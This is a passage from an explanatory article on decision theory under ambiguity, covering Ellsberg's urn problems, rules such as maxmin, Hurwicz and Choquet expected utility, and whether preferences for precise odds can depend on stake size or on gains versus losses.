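# Betting on precise versus vague probabilities: why choices can depend on stake size and on gain or loss

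## Bets with known and unknown odds, and the choice pattern to be explained

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure of the outcome. It typically treats such choices as bets, including buying a lottery ticket, planting a crop, having surgery or investing in a new company. The odds of some bets are known, as with a fair coin that lands heads half the time, but for most bets people can only estimate the odds roughly. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921, and since the 1960s experimenters have studied how much it affects people's choices. People often prefer known odds, and the strength of that preference may depend on the amount of money at stake and on whether they could win or lose it.

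A person chooses between two bets on the same prize. The precise bet pays the prize with probability 0.5. The vague bet pays it with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8, which the person would put at 0.55 if asked for a single figure. For example, each bet could be a draw from an urn of 100 balls. The precise urn has 50 winning balls. The vague urn has at least 30 winning balls and at least 20 losing balls, and the person is told nothing about the other 50. Splitting those 50 evenly gives 55 winning balls.

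For a prize of 10 euros, someone takes the vague bet. For a prize of 1,000 euros, with the same two urns on the table and nothing new learned about either, the same person takes the precise bet. Here is what each bet pays on average:

| Prize | Precise bet | Vague bet at 0.3 | Vague bet at 0.55 | Vague bet at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 euros | 5 | 3 | 5.50 | 8 |
| 1,000 euros | 500 | 300 | 550 | 800 |

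Many people will find this pair of choices quite natural. For 10 euros, the quality of the estimate hardly seems to matter, but for 1,000 euros, a chance that could be as low as 0.3 is more worrying. Yet every figure in the lower row is exactly 100 times the figure above it, so whatever made the vague bet better for 10 euros seems to make it better for 1,000 as well.

A probability is precise when a single number gives it, and vague when a person knows only a range in which it lies. A person's best guess is the single probability they would name if pressed, here 0.55. The stake is the sum that can be won or lost. Ambiguity means that the probabilities that matter to a choice are not known. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, thought "vagueness" might be the better word, but "ambiguity" became the usual term. When the best guesses of the two probabilities are equal, someone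 who prefers the precise bet is ambiguity averse, and someone who prefers the vague bet is ambiguity seeking.

The set of probabilities behind the best guess contains every probability assignment the person takes seriously. The lowest and highest values it gives an event are that event's lower and upper probabilities, so winning the vague bet has a lower probability of 0.3 and an upper probability of 0.8. Losing it has a lower probability of 0.2 and an upper probability of 0.7, because the probabilities of winning and losing add up to 1 in each assignment. Unsteadiness, such as saying 0.55 on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday, can affect almost any measurement of opinion and is different from having a wide range. The economist Daniel Ellsberg insisted on this difference in his 1962 doctoral thesis, published in 2001 as *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*. He argued that a range can remain after careful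 thought has removed every inconsistency, because the person's information does not settle the matter any further.

The standard theory of rational choice has no place for the range. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lays it out, the theory has three parts: a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it; a probability function, which gives each event one number between 0 and 1; and the rule that people should rank options by expected utility, the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, summed. For a bet that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, the expected utility is

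p × u(x) + (1 − p) × u(0).

With u(0) set to zero, a bet is worth p × u(x). If the bettor uses the best guess, the vague bet is worth 0.55 × u(x) and the precise bet 0.5 × u(x), so the vague bet is better for every prize with positive utility. This remains true if the bettor is cautious about money and each extra euro counts for less. If utility is the square root of the sum, for example, the vague bet scores 1.74 against 1.58 for a prize of 10 euros, and 17.4 against 15.8 for 1,000 euros. A more sharply curved utility function would lower the value of both bets but not change their order. If the bettor uses some other single probability for the vague bet, that bet is better at both prizes when the probability is above 0.5, and the precise bet is better at both when it is below 0.5.

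### Ellsberg's two problems

People do not always bet as if they had one probability for each event. Ellsberg drew attention to this in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) with two problems that need only coloured balls and a $100 prize.

In the two-urn problem, one urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion, with anywhere from 0 to 100 red. The other holds 50 red and 50 black. You win $100 if you draw a ball of the winning colour and nothing otherwise. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, whichever urn they draw from. But when red wins, most choose to draw from the 50–50 urn, and they choose it again when black wins.

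Suppose such a person did have a single probability r for drawing red from the unknown urn, so that black has probability 1 − r. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0, the expected utility of each bet equals its chance of winning. Choosing the 50–50 urn for red then means that 0.5 > r, and choosing it for black means that 0.5 > 1 − r, so r would have to be both below and above 0.5, which is impossible. The contradiction remains even if the bettor suspects that the experimenter put fewer red balls than black in the unknown urn. If r is 0.4, the choice on red makes sense, but black then has a probability of 0.6 and the bettor should prefer the unknown urn when black wins. The small minority who prefer the unknown urn for both colours face the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed.

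The preference is more than a way of breaking ties. Many of the people Ellsberg questioned still chose the known urn when it held 49 balls of the winning colour and 51 of the other. Letting them first draw a few balls from the unknown urn, say two red and two black, made them somewhat less reluctant to bet on it, but the pattern remained.

The three-colour problem uses one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion.

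| Bet | Red (30) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

People asked to choose between I and II, and then between III and IV, very often choose I and IV. If R, B and Y are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring I to II means R > B, and preferring IV to III means B + Y > R + Y. Subtracting Y from both sides of the second inequality gives B > R, which contradicts the first. Again, no assignment of probabilities fits these choices, whatever the utility of $100.

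The step in which yellow drops out is an application of the sure-thing principle, which requires that a choice between two options not depend on what they pay in circumstances where both pay the same. The principle is one of a short list of postulates set out by the statistician Leonard Savage, who proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices obey them all will choose as if maximising expected utility with a single probability function. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and bets III and IV both pay $100 on yellow. Apart from that, III is the same as I and IV is the same as II, so anyone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV.

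The three-colour problem also shows why a set of probabilities holds more information than a list of ranges. The probability of black lies between 0 and 2/3, and so does the probability of yellow. Every assignment in the set also makes B and Y add up to 2/3, so the probability of "black or yellow" is exactly 2/3, which is why bet IV is attractive. The two ranges alone would leave that probability uncertain.

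Ellsberg first posed these problems as thought experiments. According to Zappia (2015), in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox*, he ran no laboratory sessions but tried the problems out at seminars, mostly on faculty members at Chicago, Harvard, Northwestern, Yale and the RAND Corporation. Savage was one of those who wanted to keep their contradictory choices after thinking them over. These audiences were not representative of people in general, and later experiments with paid bets found more mixed results. Kramer and Budescu (1999), in *Modeling Ellsberg's Paradox in Vague-Vague Cases*, gave 107 students pairs of urns with the same midpoint and prizes of $3. Where one urn was precise and the midpoint was 50 winning balls in 100, the most common response was the contradictory one, with students choosing the precise urn for both colours in 39% of cases. They were indifferent both times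 in 18% and chose the vague urn both times in 11%.

Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models*, gave a version of the two-urn problem to a representative sample of over 3,000 Americans, with a prize of $15. They estimated each person's matching probability, the known chance of winning that the person finds exactly as good as the vague bet for the same prize. The known box first offered a 50% chance. In the next round it offered 25% if the respondent had chosen it and 75% if they had chosen the unknown box, and the adjustments continued for up to four rounds. Someone with a matching probability of 30% values the vague bet as if its chance of winning were 20 percentage points below 50%. By this measure, 52% of the sample were ambiguity averse, 38% were ambiguity seeking and 10% were neutral. von Gaudecker, Wogrolly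 and Zimpelmann (2022), in *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes*, measured attitudes in six waves of a broad population survey. They found the same spread between people, but each person's attitudes were fairly stable over time, which noise alone would not produce.

### Long shots

Ellsberg recognised that people sometimes prefer unknown odds. His 1961 article described only the cautious pattern, which a footnote in his thesis, *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*, attributes to ease of exposition. The thesis adds a case in which the preference reverses. Two urns contain balls of ten colours, in equal numbers in one urn and in unknown numbers in the other. If the prize is for drawing any colour but green, most people prefer the known urn, which gives them a 90% chance of winning. If the prize is for drawing green, some of the same people, including Ellsberg, choose the unknown urn. Others who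 had readily violated Savage's postulates in every earlier problem made this choice with some embarrassment, as if it were wishful thinking.

If the odds are vague and the best guess at the chance of winning is 0.1, the true chance could be much higher but not much lower, since it cannot fall below zero. If the best guess is 0.9, the reverse is true. A person who gives some weight to both the best and the worst reasonable case may therefore prefer known odds when winning is likely and vague odds when it is unlikely.

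Later data support this fairly well. In the American survey, Dimmock and colleagues found that 60% of respondents made ambiguity-seeking choices when one colour in ten won, and 58% made ambiguity-averse choices when nine in ten did. The students studied by Kramer and Budescu showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Averaged over the two colours, they chose the vague urn in about a third of cases when the chance of winning centred on 20% and in about a fifth when it centred on 80%, but they chose the precise urn more often at both levels. Crockett, Izhakian and Jamison tested both of the 1961 problems in *Ellsberg's Hidden Paradox* and found ambiguity aversion for likely gains and weak ambiguity seeking for unlikely ones. Both tendencies were much weaker in the three-colour version, so how an experimenter frames the vagueness also matters.

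### Disliking vagueness, and disliking it more for larger sums

Whether people dislike vagueness at all, whether that dislike changes with the sum, and whether it differs between winning and losing are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Every choice in Ellsberg's two problems has the same $100 prize, the American survey used $15 throughout, and the student experiment used $3. Results like these show how people feel about vagueness at one prize, but not whether they feel differently about it at 10 euros than at 1,000 euros.

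A bettor's matching probability for a vague bet is the known chance of winning the same prize that they find exactly as good. Suppose that in the running example, where the best guess for the vague bet is 0.55, a bettor's matching probability is 0.45 at every prize. This bettor dislikes vagueness and takes the precise bet, with its chance of 0.5, whether the prize is 10 euros or 1,000. A second bettor, whose matching probability is 0.53 at every prize, also dislikes vagueness, but by 2 percentage points instead of 10, and takes the vague bet both times. A bettor switches from the vague bet to the precise one only if their matching probability falls from above 0.5 to below it as the prize grows.

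Ellsberg's subjects violated the sure-thing principle. The bettor who changes urns when the prize goes from 10 to 1,000 euros violates a different postulate, Savage's fourth, which requires that the size of the prize not affect which event a person prefers to bet on.

This pattern also differs from ordinary caution about large sums. Most people would sell a coin-flip bet that pays 10 euros for about 5 euros, but one that pays 1,000 euros for well under 500. This risk aversion lowers the price of both precise and vague bets, so finding that people pay proportionally less for vague bets at higher stakes is not, by itself, evidence about the effect of vagueness.

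In 1961, Ellsberg suggested that the size of the stake could matter. He imagined a critic pressing a cautious bettor to trust a best guess. The bettor answers, "I'd back it if we were betting with pennies," but adds that for important stakes it seems sensible to ask how bad things might reasonably get. Ellsberg did not develop this idea, and the decision rule in the same article, a weighted mixture of the best guess and the worst reasonable case, does not make caution depend on the stake.

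The economist Brian Hill took it up half a century later in *Confidence and decision* (Hill 2013). In the paper's opening example, a regional governor must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. Experts disagree about how likely the fumes are to reach the fields, but a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 seems a fair summary, and the governor approves the factory on that basis. The factory is never built, and the next proposal for the same land is a plantation of genetically modified maize. Its pollen would reach the neighbouring fields with the same probability, since it depends on the same winds, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times larger. The governor now hesitates to rely on the figure that was good enough before.

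Hill then simplifies the story to an urn with a million balls, each red or blue. The governor knows for certain that at least 990,000 are blue and at least one is red. Advisers estimate that no more than ten are red. The small bet pays $10,000 on blue and loses $1 million on red, and the large bet multiplies both sums by a thousand. If ten balls are red, the small bet is worth $9,989.90 on average and the large one nearly $10 million. If 10,000 are red, the most there could be given what the governor knows, the small bet is worth minus $100 and the large one minus $100,000. At either figure, the average value is positive for both bets or negative for both. Accepting the small bet and refusing the large one therefore means relying on the advisers in one case and not in the other. Hill regards this as perfectly reasonable, because the larger the stakes, the more confidence one should have in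 a probability judgement before relying on it.

A bet can change from a gain to a loss without any change in the size of its stake. In the running example, the person would then face either a 0.5 chance of losing 1,000 euros or a chance between 0.3 and 0.8 of losing it. Dimmock and colleagues also asked about losses, using imaginary money, and the ambiguity aversion they had found for gains tended to turn into ambiguity seeking. *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses* (Baillon and Bleichrodt, 2015) used bets on stock indices and found that people avoided vague odds when a gain was likely or a loss unlikely, and preferred them when a gain was unlikely or a loss likely. A person could show this whole pattern even if their choices were the same for 10 euros as for 1,000.

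### Unequal and equal best guesses

In the running example, the best guess for the vague bet's probability of winning is 0.55, against a known 0.5 for the precise bet. A cautious person, as Ellsberg puts it in *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*, demands a higher best guess before giving up known odds. Here it is five percentage points higher. Suppose dislike of vagueness lowers this person's matching probability by two points when the prize is 10 euros and by ten points when it is 1,000. The matching probability then drops from 0.53 to 0.45, and the person switches from the vague bet to the precise one. The switch requires only that the person's dislike of vagueness, present at both stakes, be stronger at the higher one.

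The switch is much harder to explain when the vague bet no longer has the higher best guess. If at least 25 balls in the vague urn win and at least 25 lose, the chance of winning lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and the best guess is 0.5, the same as for the precise bet. A person who takes the vague bet for 10 euros must then value it above a known chance of 0.5, and so must like vagueness at that prize. To take the precise bet for 1,000 euros, the same person must dislike vagueness at that prize. A dislike that starts at zero and grows with the prize can't explain this, because with no dislike the two bets are exactly equal and the person has no reason to take the vague one. Any decision rule under which people are averse or neutral to vagueness at every stake can therefore at most produce the switch when the best guesses are unequal.

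Indifference can look like a switch in preference. Someone who is indifferent between the urns for 10 euros may pick the vague one arbitrarily, then choose the precise one for 1,000 euros because they prefer it. To check for this, an experimenter can add one winning ball to the precise urn, much like Ellsberg's 49 balls against 51, and see whether the person still takes the vague one.

On the other hand, the version with equal best guesses is easier to interpret when it does occur. In the two-urn problem, people's indifference between red and black is good evidence that their best guess is one half. There is no comparable evidence for the 0.55. An observer may take that figure from the middle of the range while the bettor thinks the probability is 0.48, and the bettor could then choose the precise bet for 1,000 euros without disliking vagueness.

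People may also switch from ambiguity seeking at small stakes to ambiguity aversion at large ones. At a prize of $15, 38% of the American sample were ambiguity seeking when the best guess was fifty-fifty, and 60% were when it was one in ten. Some of them might well turn cautious if the prize were $15,000. If this switch occurs when the best guess equals the known probability, it is probably easiest to find at low probabilities, where many people already prefer vague odds for small sums.

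## Why the size of the prize makes no difference under the standard rules

A bettor who switches from the vague bet to the precise one as the prize grows must have a matching probability that falls with the prize. Economists have proposed many decision rules for people who dislike vagueness, mostly with Ellsberg's problems in mind. Under the oldest and best-known of these rules, the matching probability is the same for every prize.

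A little algebra shows why. Take a bet that pays x if an event E happens and nothing otherwise. Under each of these rules, its value has the form

W(E) × u(x) + (1 − W(E)) × u(0).

The event weight W(E) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much E counts in the decision. For someone with a single probability for E, the weight is that probability. It may be lower for someone wary of vagueness. With u(0) set to zero, the bet is worth W(E) × u(x).

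When both urns offer the same prize x, the vague bet is better if W(vague) × u(x) > W(precise) × u(x). Since u(x) is positive, dividing both sides by it leaves W(vague) > W(precise). This condition does not depend on the prize, so the choice is the same for 10 euros as for 1,000.

If people take known chances at face value, the event weight is also the matching probability, which is the known chance m of winning x that is as good as the vague bet. The two are equal because m × u(x) = W(vague) × u(x), and u(x) cancels. Some people instead treat a known chance of 0.5 as if it were, say, 0.45. This changes W(precise) by the same amount at both prizes, so the prize still cancels.

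### Five ways of weighing the vague urn

W(vague) depends on the rule. Under expected utility, it is the best guess, 0.55, and the bettor takes the vague bet at every prize.

The maxmin rule replaces the best guess with the worst case. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, started from the idea that someone facing Ellsberg's unknown urn has too little information to settle on one probability assignment and so considers a whole set of them. For each option f, the bettor works out the expected utility under every assignment P in the set C and keeps the lowest:

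J(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility of f under P.

The bettor then chooses the option with the highest J. For the vague urn, the lowest expected utility comes from the assignment with 30 winning balls, whether the prize is 10 euros or 1,000, because fewer winning balls are worse in both cases. The vague bet is therefore worth 0.3 × u(x) and the precise bet 0.5 × u(x), so the bettor always takes the precise bet. The bettor's set of assignments need not match the range the experimenter announces, however. Someone who dismisses every composition with fewer than 52 winning balls has a lower probability of 0.52, and the maxmin rule then favours the vague bet at every prize.

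The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 to mix the worst case with the best. Applied directly to the payoffs, his rule makes the two urns equally good, since either bet can pay x or nothing. Ellsberg used this point to show that the older worst-case rules, which looked only at payoffs, could not account for his two problems. Applied to expected utilities, the Hurwicz rule gives weight a to the lowest value over the set and 1 − a to the highest, so that

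W(vague) = 0.3a + 0.8(1 − a) = 0.8 − 0.5a.

This is below 0.5, and the precise bet is better, whenever a is above 0.6. The bettor knows nothing about 50 of the balls in the vague urn, and the rule counts a share a of them as losers. If more than 30 of them count as losers, fewer than 50 winners remain, so the precise urn is better. *A “Risky” Perspective on Uncertainty* (Burghart, Epper and Fehr, 2014), which adapted this rule for an experiment, describes a as the measure of "an everywhere-constant ambiguity attitude".

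The Hurwicz rule allows a bettor's preference between known and unknown odds to reverse as the likelihood of winning changes. In Ellsberg's ten-colour urns, suppose that the unknown urn could hold any share of green balls from none to all, and that a is 0.7. A bet on green has a weight of 0.3 in the unknown urn and 0.1 in the known one, so the bettor prefers unknown odds. A bet that the ball is not green has a weight of 0.3 in the unknown urn and 0.9 in the known one, so the bettor prefers known odds. Raising the prize changes neither preference.

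Ellsberg's own rule mixes the worst case with the best guess instead of the best case. With weight r on the best guess,

W(vague) = 0.55r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.25r,

which is above 0.5 only if r is above 0.8. To illustrate the rule on the three-colour problem, Ellsberg set r at 1/4. The bet on black has a best guess of 1/3 and a worst case of 0, so its weight is 1/12, well below the 1/3 for red. The bet on red or yellow has a best guess of 2/3 and a worst case of 1/3, which gives 5/12 against 2/3 for black or yellow. These are the choices Ellsberg most often met with. He then supposed that a sample of balls made the bettor more confident and raised r to 3/4. The two weights rise to 1/4 and 7/12, closer to the known odds but still below them. In the running example, an r of 3/4 gives the vague bet a weight of 0.4875, and the precise bet stays just ahead.

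Ellsberg noted that a bettor who follows his rule seems to have probabilities that depend on the payoffs. The worst case for a bet on black is an urn with few black balls, and the worst case for a bet on yellow is an urn with few yellow ones, so no single assignment of probabilities explains both. But multiplying every utility in a bet by a hundred does not change the worst assignment, because the worst case depends only on which outcomes are better and on the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

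David Schmeidler had earlier developed a theory that drops the set of probabilities and starts from the event weights. As Zappia notes, the theory follows Ellsberg in letting the weights of red and black in the unknown urn sum to less than the weight of "red or black". A person might give 0.4 to each colour and 1 to the two together. Ozbek (2026), in *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity*, states the conditions on such weights, which are that the impossible event has weight 0, the certain event has weight 1, and an event never has less weight than another event it contains. The weights of separate events need not add up to the weight of those events combined.

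When a bet has several outcomes, these weights are combined in a sum named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. The bettor starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds each increase in utility to the next better outcome, multiplied by the weight of the event that the bet pays at least that much. Take a bet on the three-colour urn with a utility of 10 on yellow, 4 on black and 0 on red, and let yellow have weight 1/6 and "black or yellow" 2/3. The step from 0 to 4 adds 4 × 2/3, and the step from 4 to 10 adds 6 × 1/6, for a total of about 3.67. Multiplying all three utilities by 100 multiplies the total by 100 too, to about 367. If the bet has only one step, from nothing to x, Choquet expected utility is again W(E) × u(x), so any fixed weight for the vague urn leads to the same choice whatever the size of the prize.

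For bets of this kind, the maxmin rule is equivalent to Choquet expected utility with the lower probability as the event weight. The two theories differ on some bets with more outcomes. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that the theories agree on all bets if two conditions hold. First, the weights are convex, meaning that the weight of "A or B" plus the weight of "A and B" is at least the weight of A plus the weight of B. Second, the set contains every probability assignment that gives each event at least its weight.

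The table below uses sample values for each rule and, for simplicity, sets utility equal to the amount in euros. The precise bet is worth 5 with the smaller prize and 500 with the larger one.

| Rule | Weight of the vague bet | Worth at 10 euros | Worth at 1,000 euros | Choice at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.55 | 5.50 | 550 | vague |
| Maxmin | 0.30 | 3.00 | 300 | precise |
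| Hurwicz, a = 0.4 | 0.60 | 6.00 | 600 | vague |
| Hurwicz, a = 0.7 | 0.45 | 4.50 | 450 | precise |
| Ellsberg, r = 0.9 | 0.525 | 5.25 | 525 | vague |
| Ellsberg, r = 0.5 | 0.425 | 4.25 | 425 | precise |
| Choquet, weight 0.47 | 0.47 | 4.70 | 470 | precise |

### Certainty independence

These rules all satisfy one axiom, which Gilboa and Schmeidler introduced for the maxmin rule and named certainty independence. In their framework, a bet gives the person a lottery with known odds in each possible state of the world, and a constant bet gives the same lottery in every state, so there is nothing vague about it. To mix a bet f with a constant bet h, use a device with known odds that gives the person f with chance α and h with chance 1 − α. The axiom requires that for all bets f and g, every constant bet h and every α strictly between 0 and 1,

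f ≻ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h,

where ≻ means "is preferred to". Someone who prefers f to g must also prefer some chance of f to the same chance of g, if the alternative is the same h either way.

Expected utility satisfies a stronger version, in which h can be any bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this up because mixing two vague bets can remove the vagueness. Suppose a person finds a bet on red and a bet on black from the unknown urn equally good, and tosses a fair coin to choose between them. The chance of winning is then exactly one half whatever the urn holds, so someone who dislikes vagueness may well prefer the coin toss to either bet. The stronger axiom rules out that preference. The weaker axiom allows it, because mixing with a constant bet cannot offset vagueness in this way.

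It still rules out the switch. Let f be the vague bet for 1,000 euros, g the precise bet for 1,000 euros, and h getting nothing for sure. Let α be the known chance of winning 1,000 euros that the person finds exactly as good as 10 euros for sure. This α is 0.01 if utility is proportional to money, and 0.1 if utility is the square root of the amount.

In the mixture αf + (1 − α)h, a winning ball from the vague urn gives a chance α of 1,000 euros, which is as good as 10 euros, and a losing ball gives nothing. The mixture is therefore as good as the vague bet for 10 euros in every state, so a person who cares only about what happens in each state must find the two equally good overall. In the same way, αg + (1 − α)h is as good as the precise bet for 10 euros. Under certainty independence, mixing f and g with h in the same proportion does not change which one the person prefers, so the person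 makes the same choice between the urns for 10 euros as for 1,000.

Gilboa and Schmeidler use a similar argument to show that multiplying every utility in a bet by the same positive number multiplies the bet's value by that number, however many outcomes the bet has, and that adding a constant to every utility adds that constant to the value. A person's preferences satisfy certainty independence, some ordinary consistency requirements and the preference for hedging exactly when the person follows the maxmin rule for some set of probabilities. The axiom behind Choquet expected utility is stronger and implies certainty independence. The Hurwicz rule and Ellsberg's rule also satisfy certainty independence, because each is a weighted sum of quantities that change in proportion to the utilities.

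In this framework, halving the chance of a prize has the same effect as halving its utility, so an experimenter can test the scaling requirement without changing the prize. Baillon and Placido (2019), in *Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion*, describe an urn with ten red balls and ten others that are yellow or green in unknown proportion. A maxmin bettor who thinks there are between three and seven yellow balls has a matching probability of 3/20, or 0.15, for a bet on yellow. If the experimenter removes the red balls, the lowest chance is 3/10 and the matching probability doubles to 0.30. It should double for anyone who satisfies certainty independence, or even a weaker axiom that covers only mixtures with the worst possible outcome. Baillon and Placido use this weaker axiom to define constant relative ambiguity aversion. A failure to double would count against both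 axioms, but it would have implications for larger prizes only if the person treats known chances as expected utility requires.

### How far the cancellation reaches

The same result holds when the losing outcome is not zero. If two bets both pay a when they win and a smaller sum b when they lose, each is worth u(b) + W(E) × (u(a) − u(b)), so the choice depends only on the event weights. This is also true of bets that lose either a given sum or nothing. Under rules that weight events differently for gains and losses, switching from gains to losses can change the choice, but the size of the loss still makes no difference.

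The cancellation depends on comparing two bets with the same pair of outcomes, but in Hill's factory example the governor accepts or refuses a single bet that can win or lose money. When both sums grow a thousandfold, their utilities need not grow in proportion. A governor who maximises expected utility could accept the small bet and refuse the large one using the same single probability, if a loss of $1 billion seems to him far more than a thousand times as bad as a loss of $1 million. Refusing the large bet is therefore weaker evidence that the governor distrusts the experts' figure than it first appears. Choosing between a precise and a vague urn for the same prize avoids this problem.

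### What must give way for a switch

The event weight may depend on the size of the prize. Ellsberg's remark about backing a guess "with pennies" suggests this, and his rule would produce the switch if r were 0.9 for 10 euros and 0.5 for 1,000, since the weight of the vague bet would fall from 0.525 to 0.425. But Ellsberg defined r as the person's confidence in the best guess given their information, and a larger prize doesn't change that information. For r to fall as the prize grows, it would also have to reflect how much confidence the person requires.

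In the same 1961 journal symposium as Ellsberg, the economist William Fellner proposed a related rule, under which people who feel unsure of a probability act on a "slanted" version of it. Someone whose best guess is 0.55 might bet as if it were 0.45. Ellsberg wrote that Fellner starts with a single set of weights and then corrects for ambiguity, and that neither the weights nor the correction depends on the payoffs. Ellsberg admitted that he was not entirely clear what decision rule followed, but on his reading the slant is the same for 10 euros as for 1,000. The rule therefore would not explain the switch, whereas a slant that grew with the prize would have explained it half a century before Hill.

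Ozbek's theory does let the weights move. They depend on the certainty equivalent of the bet, the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good, measured in utility. All bets with the same certainty equivalent use the same event weights, but bets at different levels may use different ones. Suppose, with utility proportional to money, that the weight of winning from the vague urn is 0.55 minus the certainty equivalent divided by 5,000. The certainty equivalent c of the vague bet then has to solve

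c = x × (0.55 − c/5,000).

For a prize of 10 euros, c is about 5.49, so the weight is 0.549 and the vague bet beats the precise one, which is worth 5. For 1,000 euros, c is about 458, so the weight falls to 0.458 and the precise bet is better, at 500. Ozbek proves that within this class of preferences, the weights are the same at every level if and only if adding a constant to every utility adds the same constant to the bet's certainty equivalent. A changing weight could mean that the person perceives more vagueness at higher levels or that they mind it more, and the theory does not separate the two.

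The other possibility is to keep the weights fixed and give up proportional valuation. In *Slanted Subjective Probabilities and Randomization*, a reply to two critics, Fellner (1963) asked whether several utility functions could replace slanted probabilities. If prizes won on the vague urn have their own utility v(x), we compare 0.55 × v(x) with 0.5 × u(x), and x cancels only if v and u stay in a constant ratio. Suppose u(x) = x and v(x) = x^0.97. At 10 euros the vague bet scores about 5.13 and the precise bet 5, while at 1,000 euros the vague bet scores about 447 and the precise bet 500. The scores are equal when v(x) is ten elevenths of u(x), at a prize of about 24 euros.

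## Winning versus losing: how the sign of the outcome changes the choice

Suppose drawing a ball that used to win a prize now costs the bettor the same sum, and drawing any other ball costs nothing. The precise urn holds 50 of these losing balls in 100. The vague urn holds between 25 and 75, with a best guess of 50, so the best-guess chance of losing is the same for both urns. The bettor has to draw from one of them.

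A maxmin bettor judges each urn by its worst case, which depends on whether drawing the ball wins or loses. When the ball wins, the worst vague urn holds 25 of them, so the bettor uses the lower probability and values the vague bet at 0.25 × u(x), against 0.5 × u(x) for the precise one. When the ball loses, the worst vague urn holds 75, so the bettor uses the upper probability and values the vague bet at 0.75 × u(−x), against 0.5 × u(−x) for the precise one. Because u(−x) is negative, the vague bet is again worse, and the bettor takes the precise bet in both cases.

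A Hurwicz bettor, who gives weight a to the worst case, weights the vague bet's prize by 0.75 − 0.5a and its loss by 0.25 + 0.5a. The precise bet is better for gains if the weight on the prize is below 0.5, and better for losses if the weight on the loss is above 0.5, and both are true exactly when a is above 0.5. If a is 0.7, for example, the weights are 0.40 and 0.60. Ellsberg's rule, with half the weight on the best guess, gives 0.375 and 0.625, so it leads to the same choices.

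Under every rule that satisfies certainty independence, subtracting the same amount of utility from all the outcomes of two bets does not change which bet a person prefers. Suppose a bet on either of Ellsberg's urns, the unknown one or the 50–50 one, pays 10 units of utility on black and nothing on red. Subtracting 10 from each outcome gives a bet that pays nothing on black and loses 10 on red. Under such a rule, someone who prefers the 50–50 urn when black wins must therefore also prefer it when red loses.

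Matching probabilities give an exact test of whether people weight events the same way for gains and losses. A person's matching probability for a vague loss is the known chance of losing the same sum that they find equally bad. Someone who dislikes vagueness will accept a higher known chance of losing to avoid the vague one, so for losses a matching probability above the best guess means aversion. If the same event weights apply to gains and losses, the matching probability for losing when an event happens and the matching probability for winning when it does not happen must add up to 1. Under that condition, a bettor who treats a prize on black as a known 0.45 chance of winning has to treat a loss on red as a known 0.55 chance of losing.

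### The fourfold pattern

Baillon and Bleichrodt's subjects avoided vague odds on likely gains and sought them on unlikely gains. For losses they did the opposite, seeking vague odds on likely losses and avoiding them on unlikely ones. A Hurwicz bettor with a single value of *a* can produce all four parts of this pattern, so the pattern does not rule out every rule with a fixed attitude to vagueness.

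This example again uses Ellsberg's ten-colour urns and an a of 0.7, but with losses as well as prizes. The unknown urn may still hold any share of green balls.

| Outcome | Weight in the known urn | Weight in the unknown urn | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win if green | 0.1 | 0.3 | unknown |
| Win if not green | 0.9 | 0.3 | known |
| Lose if green | 0.1 | 0.7 | known |
| Lose if not green | 0.9 | 0.7 | unknown |

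The result depends on the range extending much further above the best guess of 0.1 than below it. If a bettor with an a of 0.7 instead thought that the share of green lay between 0 and 0.2, the worst and best cases would be equally far from the best guess, and the bettor would choose the known urn in every row.

At even odds, by contrast, no fixed set of weights allows a reversal. Choosing the known urn for a fifty-fifty prize requires the weight on each colour in the unknown urn to be below 0.5, but choosing the unknown urn for a fifty-fifty loss requires each weight to be above 0.5. The choices that separate the theories are therefore in the middle of the probability scale.

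This probably helps explain how the theories ranked when Baillon and Bleichrodt compared them in two experiments, which used stock indices, a natural source of uncertainty, instead of urns. An experimenter cannot say what a person's best guess about an index should be, but can check whether that person's matching probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose exactly one of three results must occur, and someone has a matching probability of 0.4 for each result and 0.6 for any two combined. If these were ordinary probabilities, the three would add up to 1 instead of 1.2, and each pair would have the sum of its two members, 0.8. This person overvalues unlikely events and undervalues likely ones. The subjects' choices did not fit any single assignment of probabilities. Prospect theory, which gives gains and losses separate event weights, accounted for them best, while the Hurwicz rule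 and Choquet expected utility fitted them to some extent. Models in which people have the same attitude to vagueness throughout were inconsistent with most of the patterns.

Trautmann and Wakker (2018), in *Making the Anscombe-Aumann approach to ambiguity suitable for descriptive applications*, gave 45 students at Tilburg University the choice between a 50–50 urn and an unknown one, for a gain of 10 euros and for a loss. To set the loss, they first looked for the sum that each student would find as bad as winning 10 euros was good. A student who minded losses more than gains would therefore face a loss of less than 10 euros.

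They found this sum by asking the students to choose between two lotteries, each with a 20% chance of winning 10 euros and a 20% chance of losing 20. In the remaining 60% of cases, one lottery paid nothing and the other gave even chances of winning 10 euros and losing an amount that varied from 0 to 20 euros. The shared chances of winning and losing meant that neither lottery was certain, which mattered because people depart from expected utility most often when one of the options is certain.

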